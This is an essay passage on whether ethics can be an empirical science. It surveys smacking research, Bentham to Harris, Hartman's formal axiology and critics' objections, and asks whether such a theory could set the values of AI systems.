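# Can ethics be a science, and could an evidence-based ethical theory guide the values of AI?

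## What a science of ethics would be

A science of ethics would establish what people ought to do, or what is good, through observation, measurement, experiment, and theories that later findings can overturn. The ambition is more than two hundred years old. Psychologists, anthropologists and biologists already collect data on how people behave and what they approve of, and few people dispute that this work is science. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether any amount of such data could show that an act is right or wrong. The disagreement long mattered mainly to them, but it now also matters to the companies that build AI systems, because those systems advise people and act for them, and somebody has to decide what the systems will treat as right.

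### The example of smacking

One example is the question of whether parents may smack a child. Scotland and Wales have banned physical punishment, while in England and Northern Ireland a parent who smacks a child at home can still plead "reasonable punishment". Researchers have studied smacking for decades, and their findings bear on the question in different ways.

Some of the findings describe what people think. *Most parents believe physical punishment of children crosses the line*, from the NSPCC, a children's charity that campaigns for a ban, reports a YouGov poll of 3,500 adults in England. In that poll, 71% of adults and 81% of parents of under-18s called physical punishment unacceptable. *Poll*, from The Christian Institute, which opposes a ban, cites a YouGov survey of 3,692 parents in England and Northern Ireland for the charity Parentkind, in which 43% said smacking should be legal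 and 39% favoured a ban. The two results can be reconciled, since a parent can think smacking unacceptable and still not want the police involved. In the NSPCC's poll, too, support among parents fell to 59% when the question was about changing the law. Better polling could settle this, and psychologists could explain why opinion is moving. But even if every adult in England condemned smacking, that would not establish that it is wrong, since whole societies have approved of it with the same confidence.

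Other researchers study the effects of smacking. Their results can serve as advice on means, since a parent who already wants a child to behave well and succeed at school can learn from them whether smacking helps. Heilmann, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Physical punishment and child outcomes in the UK*, drew mostly on a survey that has followed about 19,000 children born between 2000 and 2002. Children whose parents punished them physically at ages 3, 5 and 7 had lower literacy scores at 7, but there was no link with numeracy. In England, young people with a history of physical punishment were also less likely to pass English at 16. Every association pointed towards harm or no effect. The researchers adjusted for household income, the mother's education and warmth, and how the child was doing at the outset, among other factors, but they state that analyses of this kind cannot establish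 causality.

Robert Larzelere, a parenting researcher at Oklahoma State University, reads the evidence differently. *Does spanking harm child development?* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Larzelere and three colleagues pooled 47 studies with 12,727 participants and found that spanking explained less than 1% of the variation in outcomes after controlling for children's earlier behaviour. For aggression and defiance, the apparent harm amounted to 0.64% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.08, and they suspect that unmeasured differences between families account for even that. They also point to randomised trials from the 1980s in which defiant young children were more likely to cooperate with time-out if they were given two open-handed swats than if they were allowed to walk away. A brief spell alone in a room worked just as well. A small average effect can still mean harm, especially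 for a practice this common. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Corporal punishment of children and health* (2026), estimates that 1.2 billion children a year undergo corporal punishment at home. Still, this is an ordinary scientific dispute, and larger trials would go a long way towards settling it if they could be run ethically.

Suppose they did settle it, and smacking turned out to harm children for no benefit. To conclude that parents should not smack, we would still need the premise that parents ought not to harm their children for no benefit, which is so widely shared that hardly anyone notices using it. Or suppose Larzelere turned out to be right, and two swats were harmless and fairly useful. A person who thinks that children have a right not to be hit would still object, just as most people would still object to lightly slapping office workers if a trial showed that it improved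 punctuality. WHO cites both the evidence that corporal punishment damages health and the claim that it violates a child's right to physical integrity and dignity. Heilmann and colleagues also explicitly base their call for a ban on both the research and "consideration of children's rights".

A science of ethics might describe moral opinion, show how to reach a given end, or establish whether the end itself is good. Hardly anyone disputes that science can do the first two, but people disagree about whether it can do the third.

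Even careful people slip from one of these to another, which causes a good deal of confusion. In June 2010 seven scholars of morality, most of them psychologists, met in Connecticut and agreed on eight points, which they published as Baumeister, Bloom and colleagues (2010), *Consensus Statement*. Seven of the points are descriptive, including that many of the psychological building blocks of morality are innate, that people often make moral judgements quickly and without deliberation, and that the brain has no single moral centre. In the eighth, the signatories observe that some moral systems support human flourishing better than others, "and therefore it is possible to make some comparative judgments". This inference holds only if flourishing is the right standard for judging moral systems, and the other seven points don't show that it is. The signatories did hedge, adding that there are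 multiple justifiable visions of flourishing. One signatory, the writer Sam Harris, had warned at the conference that describing morality, finding out what is truly good and persuading people to change are projects "easily conflated", as Harris (2013) recalls in *Thinking about Good and Evil*.

In a passage that appears in the Henry Center's *If there is no God, Murder Isn't Wrong*, the sociologist James Davison Hunter and the philosopher Paul Nedelisky identify a useful middle possibility between describing morality and demonstrating how we should live. A science of morality might give evidence for or against some moral claim. They think that scientists have so far managed only description. That seems too severe for moral claims that rest partly on facts. If someone condemns smacking solely because it damages children, for example, data can weaken the claim, and Larzelere's data do so if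 they hold up. Such evidence bears only on the factual part of the claim, however, and does not test its moral premise.

### The vocabulary

A descriptive claim about morality is about what people judge right or wrong, or why they do, such as "most adults in England find smacking unacceptable". A normative claim is about what ought to be done or what is good, such as "parents ought not to smack". An evidence-based ethical theory makes normative claims and relies mainly on empirical evidence to support them. A theory that only explains why people condemn smacking does not qualify, however good its evidence, because it makes no normative claim.

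Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and how we could know. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, so smacking children could be wrong even in a country where every parent approved of it. Anti-realists deny this. Some think moral claims express attitudes, others think they are all false, and others think their truth depends on what a person or culture accepts.

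Among realists, ethical naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, which can in principle be studied empirically. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts can't be discovered by observation, and often compare them to mathematical facts. A science that could establish what is right or wrong fits best with ethical naturalism. The word "naturalism" also has a weaker sense, which causes confusion. The textbook chapter *Evolutionary Ethics* distinguishes metaphysical naturalism from methodological naturalism, which is mainly a view about how best to study ethics. A researcher can use any of biology's methods to study ethics without believing that those methods could detect wrongness.

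Normative theories are general accounts of what makes acts right. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the best-known kind, measure results in happiness or well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. Deontologists, who base ethics on duty, hold that some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would turn out better. Virtue ethicists start from character and ask what a patient, just or kind person would do. To judge smacking, a consequentialist has to wait until the dispute between Heilmann's team and Larzelere's is settled. Someone who believes that children have a right not to be hit can judge it without that evidence, and a virtue ethicist may care most about whether the parent was angry. Data on outcomes matter most to consequentialists, which may be part of why the idea of a moral science took hold among them early.

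### From Bentham to the present

Accounts of a science of ethics usually start with the English reformer Jeremy Bentham, although Francis Hutcheson had proposed an algebra of benevolence earlier in the eighteenth century. In *Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham wrote that "the standard of right and wrong" and "the chain of causes and effects" are both fastened to the throne of pleasure and pain, meaning that these two feelings determine what people should do and explain what they actually do. He added that metaphor was no way to improve "moral science". His own method was a calculus for adding up pleasures and pains, meant above all for legislators. The calculus required stronger measurement than anyone could carry out, and "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" left minorities exposed. These two weaknesses later led reformers towards looser measures such as quality of life.

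Darwin gave the project a new foundation. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer argued that social evolution tends towards greater individualism, altruism and cooperation, and that this makes it possible to put morals on a scientific footing. He wrote in the preface that moral rules were losing the authority of their "supposed sacred origin", and that people urgently needed "rules of right conduct on a scientific basis" to replace them. Three years later, the critic Leslie Stephen published *The Science of Ethics*, which treated moral rules as conditions for the health of a society, roughly as rules of hygiene are conditions for the health of a body. Stephen conceded that he could not prove to any particular individual that virtue would make him happy.

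In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore attacked attempts to base ethics on natural science, arguing that it is a mistake to define "good" as a natural property such as pleasure or being more evolved. For decades afterwards, many English-speaking philosophers confined themselves to analysing moral language, and colleagues who brought in a theory of human nature risked being accused of doing psychology instead of philosophy.

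The American pragmatist John Dewey, by contrast, argued that the basic conceptions of morals are "neither arbitrary nor artificial". In a passage reproduced in *Evolution and Morality*, he accepted that moral customs change with social conditions, but held that the basic conceptions are not arbitrary because desire, purpose, social demand, approval and disapproval are constant wherever people live together. Dewey also denied that there is a fixed line between means and ends. If he was right, the division between advice and verdicts is less secure than it looks.

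Biologists returned to the idea in 1975, when the Harvard entomologist E. O. Wilson suggested in *Sociobiology* that the time might have come to take ethics out of philosophers' hands for a while and "biologicize" it. Five years later the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) held a symposium in San Francisco called "Is Ethics a Science?". One of its papers, Edel (1980), *Ethics-A Modest Science?*, is still among the more sensible on the subject. Abraham Edel, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that the strongest claims for a science of ethics tended to come from scientists whose own field had just gone through a revolution, and he thought they captured only the "bare bones" of ethics. He also thought the symposium should have asked how scientific ethics has become and whether it could become more so, because being scientific is a matter of degree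 and even physics was once largely myth. He guessed that ethics might do as well as political science.

Edel had two replies to the problem of ends. The first granted that science can only advise on means but denied that this matters much. People with very different values all need peace and security, so a large part of morality can rest on means that everyone requires. The second reply followed Dewey. Ultimate ends organise a field of desires and commitments, much as a broad theory organises a field of knowledge, and people revise them when they work badly over the long run. Edel gave good examples of facts changing morals. The discovery of germs displaced the idea that illness is a punishment, and insurance removed many old quarrels about who should bear a loss. But to say that an end has worked badly, one needs a standard of success, and a critic will ask what supports that standard. Edel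 would have pointed to medicine, which takes health for granted as its goal and is still a science. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether ethics has any goal as uncontroversial as health.

Historians have been less hopeful about the evolutionary branch of the project. Paul Lawrence Farber, quoted in *Evolution to Autonomy*, found that its old problems remain unsolved, including that it has no independent justification for the values it recommends and that what promotes survival differs from what people count as moral. The entry *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is milder. It treats the scientific and philosophical questions as distinct and recommends looking closely at how each bears on the other, rather than doing moral philosophy in isolation or handing morality over to science, as Wilson had proposed.

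The ambition to make ethics a science revived in 2010, the year of the Connecticut meeting and of Harris's book *The Moral Landscape*. Its supporters now had brain imaging and large cross-cultural surveys, which Spencer had lacked, but like him they still had to get from empirical findings to moral judgments.

### Why AI developers need an answer

Developers of AI systems can't leave ethical questions open the way philosophers can. Suppose the mother of a defiant four-year-old asks a chatbot whether a smack would be all right. The chatbot might answer no, answer that two light swats sometimes work, lay out the dispute and leave the choice to her, or decline to answer. Each response treats something as right. The last two are no more neutral than the others, because a developer who thought smacking plainly wrong would not want a system to present it as a matter of taste. Developers influence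 which response the chatbot gives through the examples they train it on, the answers they reward and the principles they write down. The target for AI values is whatever developers train or instruct a system to treat as good, right or permitted, and they cannot build such a system without a target.

An evidence-based ethical theory would be an attractive target for AI values. A company could defend it by pointing to findings that anyone can check, which it can't do for the opinions of its staff. But could evidence support an ethical theory, as it supports theories in medicine? And should AI systems have the values that such a theory supports?

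Someone can consistently believe that ethics can be a science and deny that an evidence-based ethical theory could guide the values of AI. Good evidence that a treatment works does not entitle a doctor to give it to a patient who refuses, and good evidence for an ethical theory might not entitle a company to build it into systems used by people who reject it. The theory could also be well supported but incomplete, and a machine that followed it to the letter would then go wrong where the evidence ran out. If ethics cannot be a science, developers would still have to choose which values to give AI, and would have to base that choice on something else, perhaps law, a vote or their own judgement.

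## The tests an evidence-based ethical theory would have to pass

Many people since Spencer's day have called their ethical theories scientific, so it helps to settle the tests before looking at the candidates. Six tests seem fair: an evidence-based ethical theory should have clear terms, use measurable quantities, make predictions that could turn out false, explain the data better than its rivals, give people a reason to act on its verdicts, and decide hard and new cases as well as easy ones.

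### The six tests

Clear terms matter because no finding can count against a claim whose terms keep changing meaning. Spencer held that good conduct is more evolved conduct. If "more evolved" means "appeared later", then tapeworms, which have lost the guts their ancestors had, are more evolved than those ancestors, and nothing follows about how to live. If it means "better", Spencer assumed what he set out to show.

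A theory that tells people to choose the greater good also needs a way to determine which good is greater, even if it is crude. Geologists, for example, usefully rank minerals by which one scratches which, without any unit of hardness. Bentham's calculus did not provide even a ranking like this, because nobody had a procedure for ranking a father's pleasure in a quiet house against his child's fear.

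Predictions have to rule something out, as the claim that smacking damages children does. The claim that virtue makes people happy often rules out nothing, because a believer can say that any unhappy person who seems virtuous is not truly virtuous or not truly unhappy.

Even a successful prediction is weak support if every rival theory makes the same one. Most people approve of a lifeguard who swims towards five drowning strangers rather than towards one. A utilitarian can explain the approval, but so can most deontologists, and so can a psychologist who thinks there are no moral truths and that evolution left us with a habit of counting heads. (Philosophers also disagree about whether approval of this kind is evidence about right and wrong at all.)

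Authority is whatever makes a theory's verdict a reason for someone to act. Suppose biologists proved that moral feelings evolved because they helped our ancestors leave more descendants. A person could accept the proof and still not conclude that they ought to have as many descendants as possible.

Reach matters because nobody needs a theory for the easy cases. The Connecticut signatories' claim that some moral systems support flourishing better than others is enough to condemn slavery, but their readers already condemned it. The claim gives little help in deciding who should get the last ventilator, or what a divorcing couple should do with their frozen embryos.

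Every science needs clear terms, measurements, risky predictions and an advantage over its rivals. The test of authority is specific to ethics, because an ethical theory must give people a reason to follow it, while an astronomer only has to work out a planet's orbit. The test of reach is partly specific to ethics, because a doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to decide immediately, with or without a theory, while physicists can leave a question open for a century.

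### Which science is the right comparison

How strictly to apply the tests depends on which science ethics should resemble, and people tend to pick the science that suits their case.

Ethics fails if the standard is physics, with exact quantities and laws that hold everywhere, but so do geology and most of psychology. The philosopher Robert Mueller made this point against Robert S. Hartman, a German-born philosopher who had promised to make ethics as precise as mathematics. Mueller cited Aristotle's remark that an educated person expects only as much precision as the subject permits. Hartman's answer, published in *Formal Axiology and Its Critics* (Edwards, 1995), was that Aristotle had also warned against applying geometry to the physical world. He liked to recall that in 1695 John Locke doubted, despite Newton, that anyone would ever make a science of nature, yet never doubted that ethics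 could be as exact as mathematics. These examples are good reasons not to say that ethics can never be a science, but they hardly show that it is ready to become one.

Economics offers a lower standard for ethics to meet. Economists divide into schools and are bad at forecasting recessions, but most people still count their subject as a science of some kind. Joseph Daleiden argued for a normative science of morality in a 1998 book. He wanted ethics to join the social sciences and called his own moral conclusions working hypotheses. But economics is accepted as a science partly because economists leave authority to others. They will estimate how many jobs would be lost by bringing inflation down, but most would say that governments and voters should decide whether to accept those losses.

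Proponents of a moral science usually prefer to compare it to medicine, as Edel did, and they accuse their critics of a double standard. Nobody calls medicine unscientific because a doctor can't refute a patient who doesn't care about his health, or because "health" has no exact definition. Physicists also have no argument that would persuade someone who doesn't value evidence. Harris asked in *The Moral Landscape* why a science of morality should have to persuade people who care nothing for anyone's well-being.

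The comparison with medicine is a good reply to anyone who demands exactness or certainty from ethics, but it is weaker as an account of moral authority. Doctors have authority over patients mainly because patients want to get well, and a patient who doesn't want treatment can usually refuse it. Morality applies even to people who reject it, such as a burglar who never agreed to respect property. And when doctors disagree about the goal itself, such as whether to prolong a dying patient's life or keep her comfortable, hospitals may refer the question to an ethics committee. A science of ethics would have no other field to refer it to. So medicine seems the fairest model for how much clarity, measurement and prediction to expect from ethics, but neither medicine nor any other science can supply ethics with an account of its authority.

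### Hartman's axiom

Hartman's work is worth examining in detail because he accepted the comparison with physics and his critics challenged him on nearly all six tests. He fled Nazi Germany in 1933 and later taught in Mexico and at the University of Tennessee. His main book, *The Structure of Value*, appeared in Spanish in 1959 and in English in 1967. He called his system formal axiology (axiology is the study of value) and meant it to do for ethics what mathematics had done for physics. It is an unusual candidate for an evidence-based theory because Hartman denied that a science must observe and predict as biology does, citing logic and musical theory as counterexamples. He said he could "predict" the violinist Jascha Heifetz's next note if he had the score. But he also claimed that a psychological test had statistically confirmed his system, and that claim can be checked in the ordinary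 way.

Hartman's axiom is that a thing is good when it has all the properties its concept requires. It is fair if it has most of them, average if it has half and bad if it has fewer than half. In an example from Edwards, a former colleague of Hartman's and one of his more sympathetic critics, a really good car has good brakes, enough power, plenty of room and a working radio, while a poor one lacks most of what we want in a car. Philosophers since Plato had asked what all good things have in common, and Hartman thought he had found the answer.

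The philosopher Héctor-Neri Castañeda reviewed the Spanish edition in 1961 and thought the axiom useless. He argued that anything with all the properties of a chair is simply a chair, so the word "good" would add nothing, and that a knee-high seat with no back is a stool rather than a bad chair. Hartman replied that there are two lists of properties. The definitional properties make something a chair, and the expositional properties make it a good one. Castañeda found the line between the two lists too obscure to use. Hartman said it was exact, because a definition contains finitely many properties and an exposition infinitely many. He accused Castañeda of attacking a piece of logic with facts about furniture, and compared this to doubting that 2 + 2 = 4 because a drunk has seen two people as four.

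The two lists answer the charge that "good" becomes redundant, but deciding what goes on the second list is harder. Mueller complained that Hartman relied on dictionaries, common consent and experts, which help least in ethics, where people most need help. Hartman said that finding the properties was not part of his system, just as finding waterfalls is not part of hydrodynamics. He acknowledged that, as a result, an American and a Russian with different concepts of democracy can each correctly call the other's democracy bad, and no common valuation is possible.

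This seriously limits what Hartman's axiom can settle, because so many moral disputes are about what belongs on the list. For example, people disagree about whether a good parent ever smacks a child. If one person's concept of a good parent includes firm discipline and another's includes never hitting, the axiom implies that both reach the right verdict for their own concept.

### Three kinds of value and their infinite numbers

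Hartman distinguished three dimensions of value. Systemic value belongs to things that exist by definition, such as numbers, rules and geometrical circles. A figure is either a circle or it isn't, so there are no bad circles. Extrinsic value belongs to things we judge as members of a kind, such as chairs, cars or workers in their jobs. Intrinsic value belongs to what is unique, above all to individual people.

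He then ranked the three by how many properties each has, since he took "better" to mean "richer in properties". A systemic thing has a finite number, *n*. An extrinsic thing has as many as there are whole numbers, an infinity written ℵ₀ (aleph-zero). A person has more than even an endless list could hold, just as a line has more points than there are whole numbers. Hartman wrote this larger infinity as ℵ₁ (aleph-one). So persons rank above things, and things above ideas.

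The mathematics is less secure than it looks, because in setting the second infinity equal to ℵ₁, Hartman assumed the continuum hypothesis, which can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. Such problems didn't worry him. "Sufficient unto the day is the rigor thereof", he wrote. He also admitted that he could have laid down rules for combining the three kinds of value without the infinite numbers.

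Nobody has counted any of these properties, which is a problem for measurement. P. Y. A. Gunter, another critic, doubted that qualities come in separate, countable units. Hartman replied that he counted words for properties, which we can look up in the dictionary. This method can't produce an infinite count, because every dictionary has a finite number of entries.

Hartman's system works best when the list of requirements is short and agreed in advance. If a job has ten requirements, a worker might meet any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of them, and only the combination with all ten is fully good. But counting can mislead even here, because a school-bus driver who meets nine of the ten is rated fair even if the missing one is sobriety. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at Pittsburgh, objected that Hartman treated all properties as equal. Hartman answered that he weighted them by counting the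 properties that each part has in turn, so that a horse's mouth is worth more to it than its foot, and its foot more than its tail. This may not fix the bus driver's rating, since it is far from obvious that sobriety has more properties than punctuality.

Hartman offered several proofs that persons have infinite value. One argues, roughly, that a person can think about every thing there is, then think about those thoughts, and so on without end, and therefore has infinitely many properties. Edwards objected that nobody actually thinks infinitely many thoughts. If value did depend on how many thoughts a person can think, people would be of unequal value, and computers might be worth more than any of us. Hartman replied that science deals with ideal cases, as geometry does when a perfect sphere touches a plane at a single point, and that mystics come close to the ideal. If observers found no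 such people, he added, "it would be just too bad for observation". He wrote in 1972 that all computers together would need a thousand years to approach one human brain. That reply is less convincing today, and Edwards's objection is a bigger problem for Hartman's theory now than when Edwards raised it.

### Why two persons would not outweigh one

Adding an infinite number of this sort to itself doesn't make it larger. The negative and positive whole numbers together form a collection no larger than either alone, because one can still pair its members with 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the same way, ℵ₁ + ℵ₁ = ℵ₁, and a million times ℵ₁ is ℵ₁. If each person has the value ℵ₁, two persons are worth as much as one.

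Edwards drew the grim conclusion that murder would seem to do no harm as long as one person was left alive. Frank Forrest, who worked out the calculus of values that Hartman had left unfinished, replied that killing is not subtraction. In the calculus, one combines two values by raising one to the power of the other, with a plus sign if they enhance each other and a minus sign if they clash. Forrest used *k* for some large finite number, the value of things and actions. Killing a person is then ℵ₁ to the power of −*k*, which he set equal to 1/ℵ₁, a very low value. (Standard arithmetic with infinite cardinals has no such fractions, so Forrest had to add rules of his own.)

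Killing is bad on this reckoning, but the result is 1/ℵ₁ whether one person is killed or a million. Forrest partly welcomed this, remarking that murder and war would probably go away if everyone found one killing as horrible as a million. He may be right, but this reckoning doesn't help the lifeguard choose between saving five swimmers and saving one.

Forrest's own example from Dickens shows the drawback. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Sydney Carton goes to the guillotine in place of Charles Darnay, who is married to Lucie, the woman Carton loves. Forrest calculated that if Carton had meant only to save the couple's lives, his sacrifice would have been heroic but not justified. It is justified because he also saves their love for each other, which the calculus raises to ℵ₂, the next infinity up. By the same rules, one person's passionate love of knowledge also scores ℵ₂, which is higher than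 the score for a million people. In other cases the calculus gives no answer. Forrest found that killing someone to prevent a slander is "indeterminate", so he could neither justify nor condemn it.

Hartman had a reasonable motive for using infinities. Robert Brumbaugh, a philosopher at Yale, pointed out that if values are finite, the pleasures of enough cannibals could add up to more than the value of the life of the man they are eating. Giving each person infinite value prevents this, but it also prevents the sums most people want to do when they can save more lives or fewer. Brumbaugh suggested adding another kind of infinite number, the ordinals, which record positions in a sequence and increase when something is added at the end. Hartman accepted the idea. Two people would then be worth more than one, but the total can depend on the order of addition. If ω is the first infinite ordinal,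 1 + ω equals ω, while ω + 1 is larger. The combined value of a person and a teapot could therefore depend on which is counted first, which is hard to justify.

### Good counterfeits and good murderers

By Hartman's axiom, a forged banknote is a good counterfeit if it has everything the concept of a counterfeit requires, such as the right paper, a convincing watermark and a plausible serial number. The better it is by this standard, the more people it cheats. Rescher made much the same objection, that bad things have definitions too, "sinners as well as saints, poisons as well as medicines".

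Hartman accepted much of this. He wrote that two cars that collide make a good wreck, and that a murderer may be good in the axiological sense if he murders well. In his view, the wreck is bad because the properties of the two cars now work against each other, and he would have said the same of a poison and the body that swallows it. He treated moral goodness separately, as something only persons can have. A person is morally good when she fulfills her own concept of herself, which Hartman expressed as "I am I" and explained as being sincere, honest and genuine. The murderer fails because his concept of himself is contradictory. Hartman believed that all selves are one at the level of intrinsic value, so whoever wants to destroy another wants to destroy himself.

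Readers who expected a formal science may feel that there is a good deal of metaphysics here. It is also unclear whether the answer works. A fanatic may be wholly sincere, and most himself when he plants the bomb. Edwards explains that Hartman distinguished authentic conscience from distorted conscience, and held that authentic conscience centrally involves ranking persons over things and things over ideas. That would condemn the fanatic, who puts an idea above people. But then the moral judgment depends on the ranking, which Edwards himself calls a set of "simple and obvious substantive value commitments" that Hartman incorporated into the system. Those commitments may well be right, but in that case the system organises a moral belief we already had rather than establishing it.

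Hartman hardly tried to establish the authority of his theory. He wrote that axiology "does not say that anyone has to apply axiology", only that those who do apply it must do so correctly. Forrest likewise said that the system contains no moral commandments. In Hartman's theory, someone who prefers his stamp collection to his neighbour has made a mistake about value, but Hartman gave him no reason to correct it.

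### The Hartman Value Profile

Hartman's best claim to evidence is the test he built on the ranking. Each of the three kinds of value can combine with itself or either of the others, well or badly, which gives eighteen combinations. Hartman had printed them in order in his book, with examples. When he taught the book to a seminar of psychoanalysts in Mexico, they told him he had written a test without knowing it. One could shuffle the items, ask a person to rank them and measure how far the result was from Hartman's order. In the Hartman Value Profile, people rank two such sets, one about the world and one about themselves. The first set includes a baby, a mathematical genius, a crackpot and slavery.

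Hartman reported that some 150,000 people in several countries had taken the test. He invited readers to give it to about twenty people and average the results, which he promised would show a correlation of between 85 and 98 percent with the order in his book. He also cited a doctoral dissertation at Tennessee that had used factor analysis to find which of the test's items vary together. Edwards reports that clinicians have used the test for diagnosis and that business consultants have used it to match people to jobs.

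All these claims come from Hartman and his followers, and they support less than he thought. Averaging the rankings of twenty people cancels out most of their individual differences, so the average can fit Hartman's order much better than any one person's ranking does. Factor analysis can show that a test has a stable structure, but researchers would have to compare the scores with something outside the test, such as how people treat each other, to learn whether it measures the capacity to value. Even close agreement with Hartman's order is poor evidence for formal axiology in particular, because a Christian, a Kantian or a utilitarian could also have predicted, without using infinite numbers, that hardly anyone would put slavery above a baby.

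It is also unclear what could count against the theory. Hartman takes it as confirmation when people rank the items in his order, but when they don't, the scorer treats the gap as a fact about them, and Edwards writes that severe deviations are "diagnostic of particular mental illnesses". A strange thermometer reading also makes us worry about the patient, but doctors have checked thermometers against independent signs of fever. Without a similar check, the test measures how far someone's ranking differs from Hartman's but can't show which ranking is mistaken.

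### Katz's science of ethics

M. C. Katz later claimed to have turned Hartman's axiology into a science of ethics. Katz's most persistent advocate online, who posts as prof on the forum of the magazine *Philosophy Now*, describes a science in *Announcing a new science* as a jumble of data, a frame of reference that orders the data, and rules for connecting the two. In this account, the data of ethics are good deeds, kindness and cooperation, along with corruption, violence and abuse. The frame of reference is Hartman's, and ethics results from applying intrinsic value to life. Prof uses "morality" as a technical term for how closely a person's conduct matches a continually improving self-image.

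Another poster, Londoner, complained that the definitions are circular. Considerate people are those with moral health, people with moral health are those of good character, and people of good character are considerate. prof answered that every definition in ordinary language is ultimately circular, and that the science would avoid this by using symbols. But replacing a vague word with a symbol leaves it just as vague. Londoner also denied that there were any data yet. People can agree on what happens in an abortion and still disagree about whether to classify it as kindness or violence, and someone has to make that choice before the frame of reference can sort the data.

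The most promising part of the case is in *Competing ethical theories*, a 2017 thread on the same forum, where prof offered a hypothesis that could be false: people who live ethically will have more harmonious lives. Londoner replied that testing this requires agreed measures of both ethics and harmony. In Londoner's example, the hypothesis would already be in doubt if Donald Trump scored 70 for harmony and 50 for ethics, and Vladimir Putin scored 75 and 45. This standard is too strict, because one exception doesn't refute a claim about what is likely, just as one healthy smoker doesn't show that smoking is safe. Prof then named the Hartman Value Profile as a measure of ethics and suggested that marriage counsellors must have one for harmony.

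With both measures, this would be a real prediction that psychologists could test on a few hundred couples. If the prediction held, people who rank eighteen items in roughly Hartman's order would quarrel less at home. An even temper might explain both the ranking and the lack of quarrelling, so researchers would have to rule that out before crediting Hartman or Katz.

A theory with an agreed measure would still have to show that the measure has authority over what we should do. Londoner imagined that everyone agreed to measure how ethical a person is by how much he gives to charity. We could then rank people exactly, but we would need "a separate and different argument" to establish whether giving to charity is good. Likewise, a woman could make her marriage more harmonious by keeping quiet about her husband's fraud, as he wants, but a study of marital harmony wouldn't tell her whether she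 should.

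## The case that right and wrong depend on measurable well-being

Sam Harris's theory has an advantage over Hartman's and Katz's because it starts from well-being, which people already want and psychologists already measure. His book *The Moral Landscape* (2010), subtitled *How Science Can Determine Human Values*, argues that right and wrong depend on well-being, which depends on facts scientists can study. *15 Years On* (van der Merwe, 2025) reports that professional philosophers have mostly dismissed the book as amateurish, but some of its critics accepted a good part of the argument.

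### Harris's argument

Harris argues that values concern the experiences of conscious creatures. In a universe of only rocks, he reasons, nothing would be good or bad, because nothing would matter to anyone. He thinks that even when people talk about duty, fairness or virtue, their values concern these experiences too, since they would drop any rule that reliably made everyone miserable.

Harris then describes "the worst possible misery for everyone", a world in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. If the word "bad" means anything, he says, that world is bad. In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) compares calling it bad to calling a self-contradictory argument illogical, and thinks that anyone who disagrees isn't making sense. It follows that easing everyone's misery makes the world better, and leaving everyone worse off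 makes it worse.

Harris then argues that how a creature feels depends on its brain and its surroundings, which both obey the laws of nature. So it is a matter of fact which changes take people away from the worst possible misery, and individuals and whole cultures can be mistaken about this. One of his examples is the Taliban, who he says are leading nobody, themselves included, towards a good life. He claims that moral questions have answers of the kind that scientists look for, not that scientists can answer most of them now.

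In a review that Harris quotes, the philosopher Thomas Nagel agreed that universal happiness is better than universal misery, and found this as obvious as that elephants are larger than mice. But he argued that some value judgements are simply true, without any physical fact that makes them true. His view supports Harris against people who think there are no moral truths, but it doesn't show that science established this particular truth.

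Readers who accept the whole argument may also be agreeing to less than Harris thinks. In *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*, the philosopher Mark Warren imagines a mechanic who sprays a customer's engine against rust but ignores the broken radio and the old oil. The mechanic explains that a car rusted through in every part is the worst possible car, that any rust makes a car worse, and that a car's condition is therefore a question about rust. The customer can accept the first two claims and still want his radio fixed. Similarly, a person can agree that universal agony is as bad as things can get and still think that injustice is bad too.

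Warren even doubts that suffering always makes the world morally worse. Suppose that history's tyrants are living comfortable afterlives, and you could press a button to give Pol Pot a cold. Many people would be tempted to press it, and they don't seem confused about what "bad" means.

### A landscape with many peaks

Harris pictures every possible way of living as a point in a landscape, where height stands for well-being and the lowest valley is the worst possible misery. There are many peaks, because very different societies might flourish equally. Two people might therefore have irreconcilable goals, like one climber set on Everest and another on K2. Harris denies that this makes morality relative, since there are wrong ways up either mountain and far more low ground than peaks. Robert Farquharson and Michael Dello-Iacovo, who defend a similar view on the Effective Altruism Forum, point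 out that we may be unable to say whether cucumber or celery is healthier, but we can still tell food from poison.

Harris expects that people would agree about most of the peaks if they could sample every possible experience and remember them all, but nobody can run that experiment. To answer anyone who still disagreed, he imagines a utopia where a few psychopaths want to torture their neighbours and Kim Jong Il enjoys his cognac less without millions starving outside. A painless "firmware update" then changes everyone's preferences, and Harris says they would recognise that they had been wrong. Perhaps they would, but people whose brains a dictator had altered to enjoy obedience would also approve of the change. Harris could answer that the obedient people are missing out on greater well-being. That may be true, but then his argument depends on the level of well-being, and the altered people's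 approval adds nothing to it.

Harris's moral landscape also ranks ways of living without requiring anyone to choose a better one. Harris admits that he buys his daughter a birthday present when the money could do more good elsewhere. He says only that it would be better to buy the present and also cure another girl's cancer, if that cost nothing extra. Harris (2014) goes further in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, writing that "there need be no imperative to be good" and that telling someone not to lie is another way of saying that lying complicates lives and undermines trust. He therefore doesn't have to prove that a selfish person must care about others, but he largely gives up on meeting the test of authority. If a mother asks whether she may smack her son, telling her that life would go slightly better if she didn't does not tell her whether it is allowed.

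### The Moral Landscape Challenge

In August 2013, after nearly three years of criticism, Harris invited anyone who thought him mistaken to prove it in under 1,000 words. The best essay would earn $2,000. If an essay changed his mind, its author would get $20,000 and Harris would publicly recant. The judge was Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher who had already reviewed the book critically. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, Blackford and Born, 2014) reports that well over 400 people entered. Perhaps most of them found merit in the book, but they didn't agree on what was wrong with it.

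Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University, won with an objection that Harris calls the value problem. Harris takes for granted that well-being is the only thing good in itself and that people ought to maximise it. No experiment supports either claim, so his science fills in the details of a moral theory that it hasn't established. Harris had already replied to this objection that every science takes some values for granted. Scientists assume the value of logic and evidence, and doctors assume the value of health.

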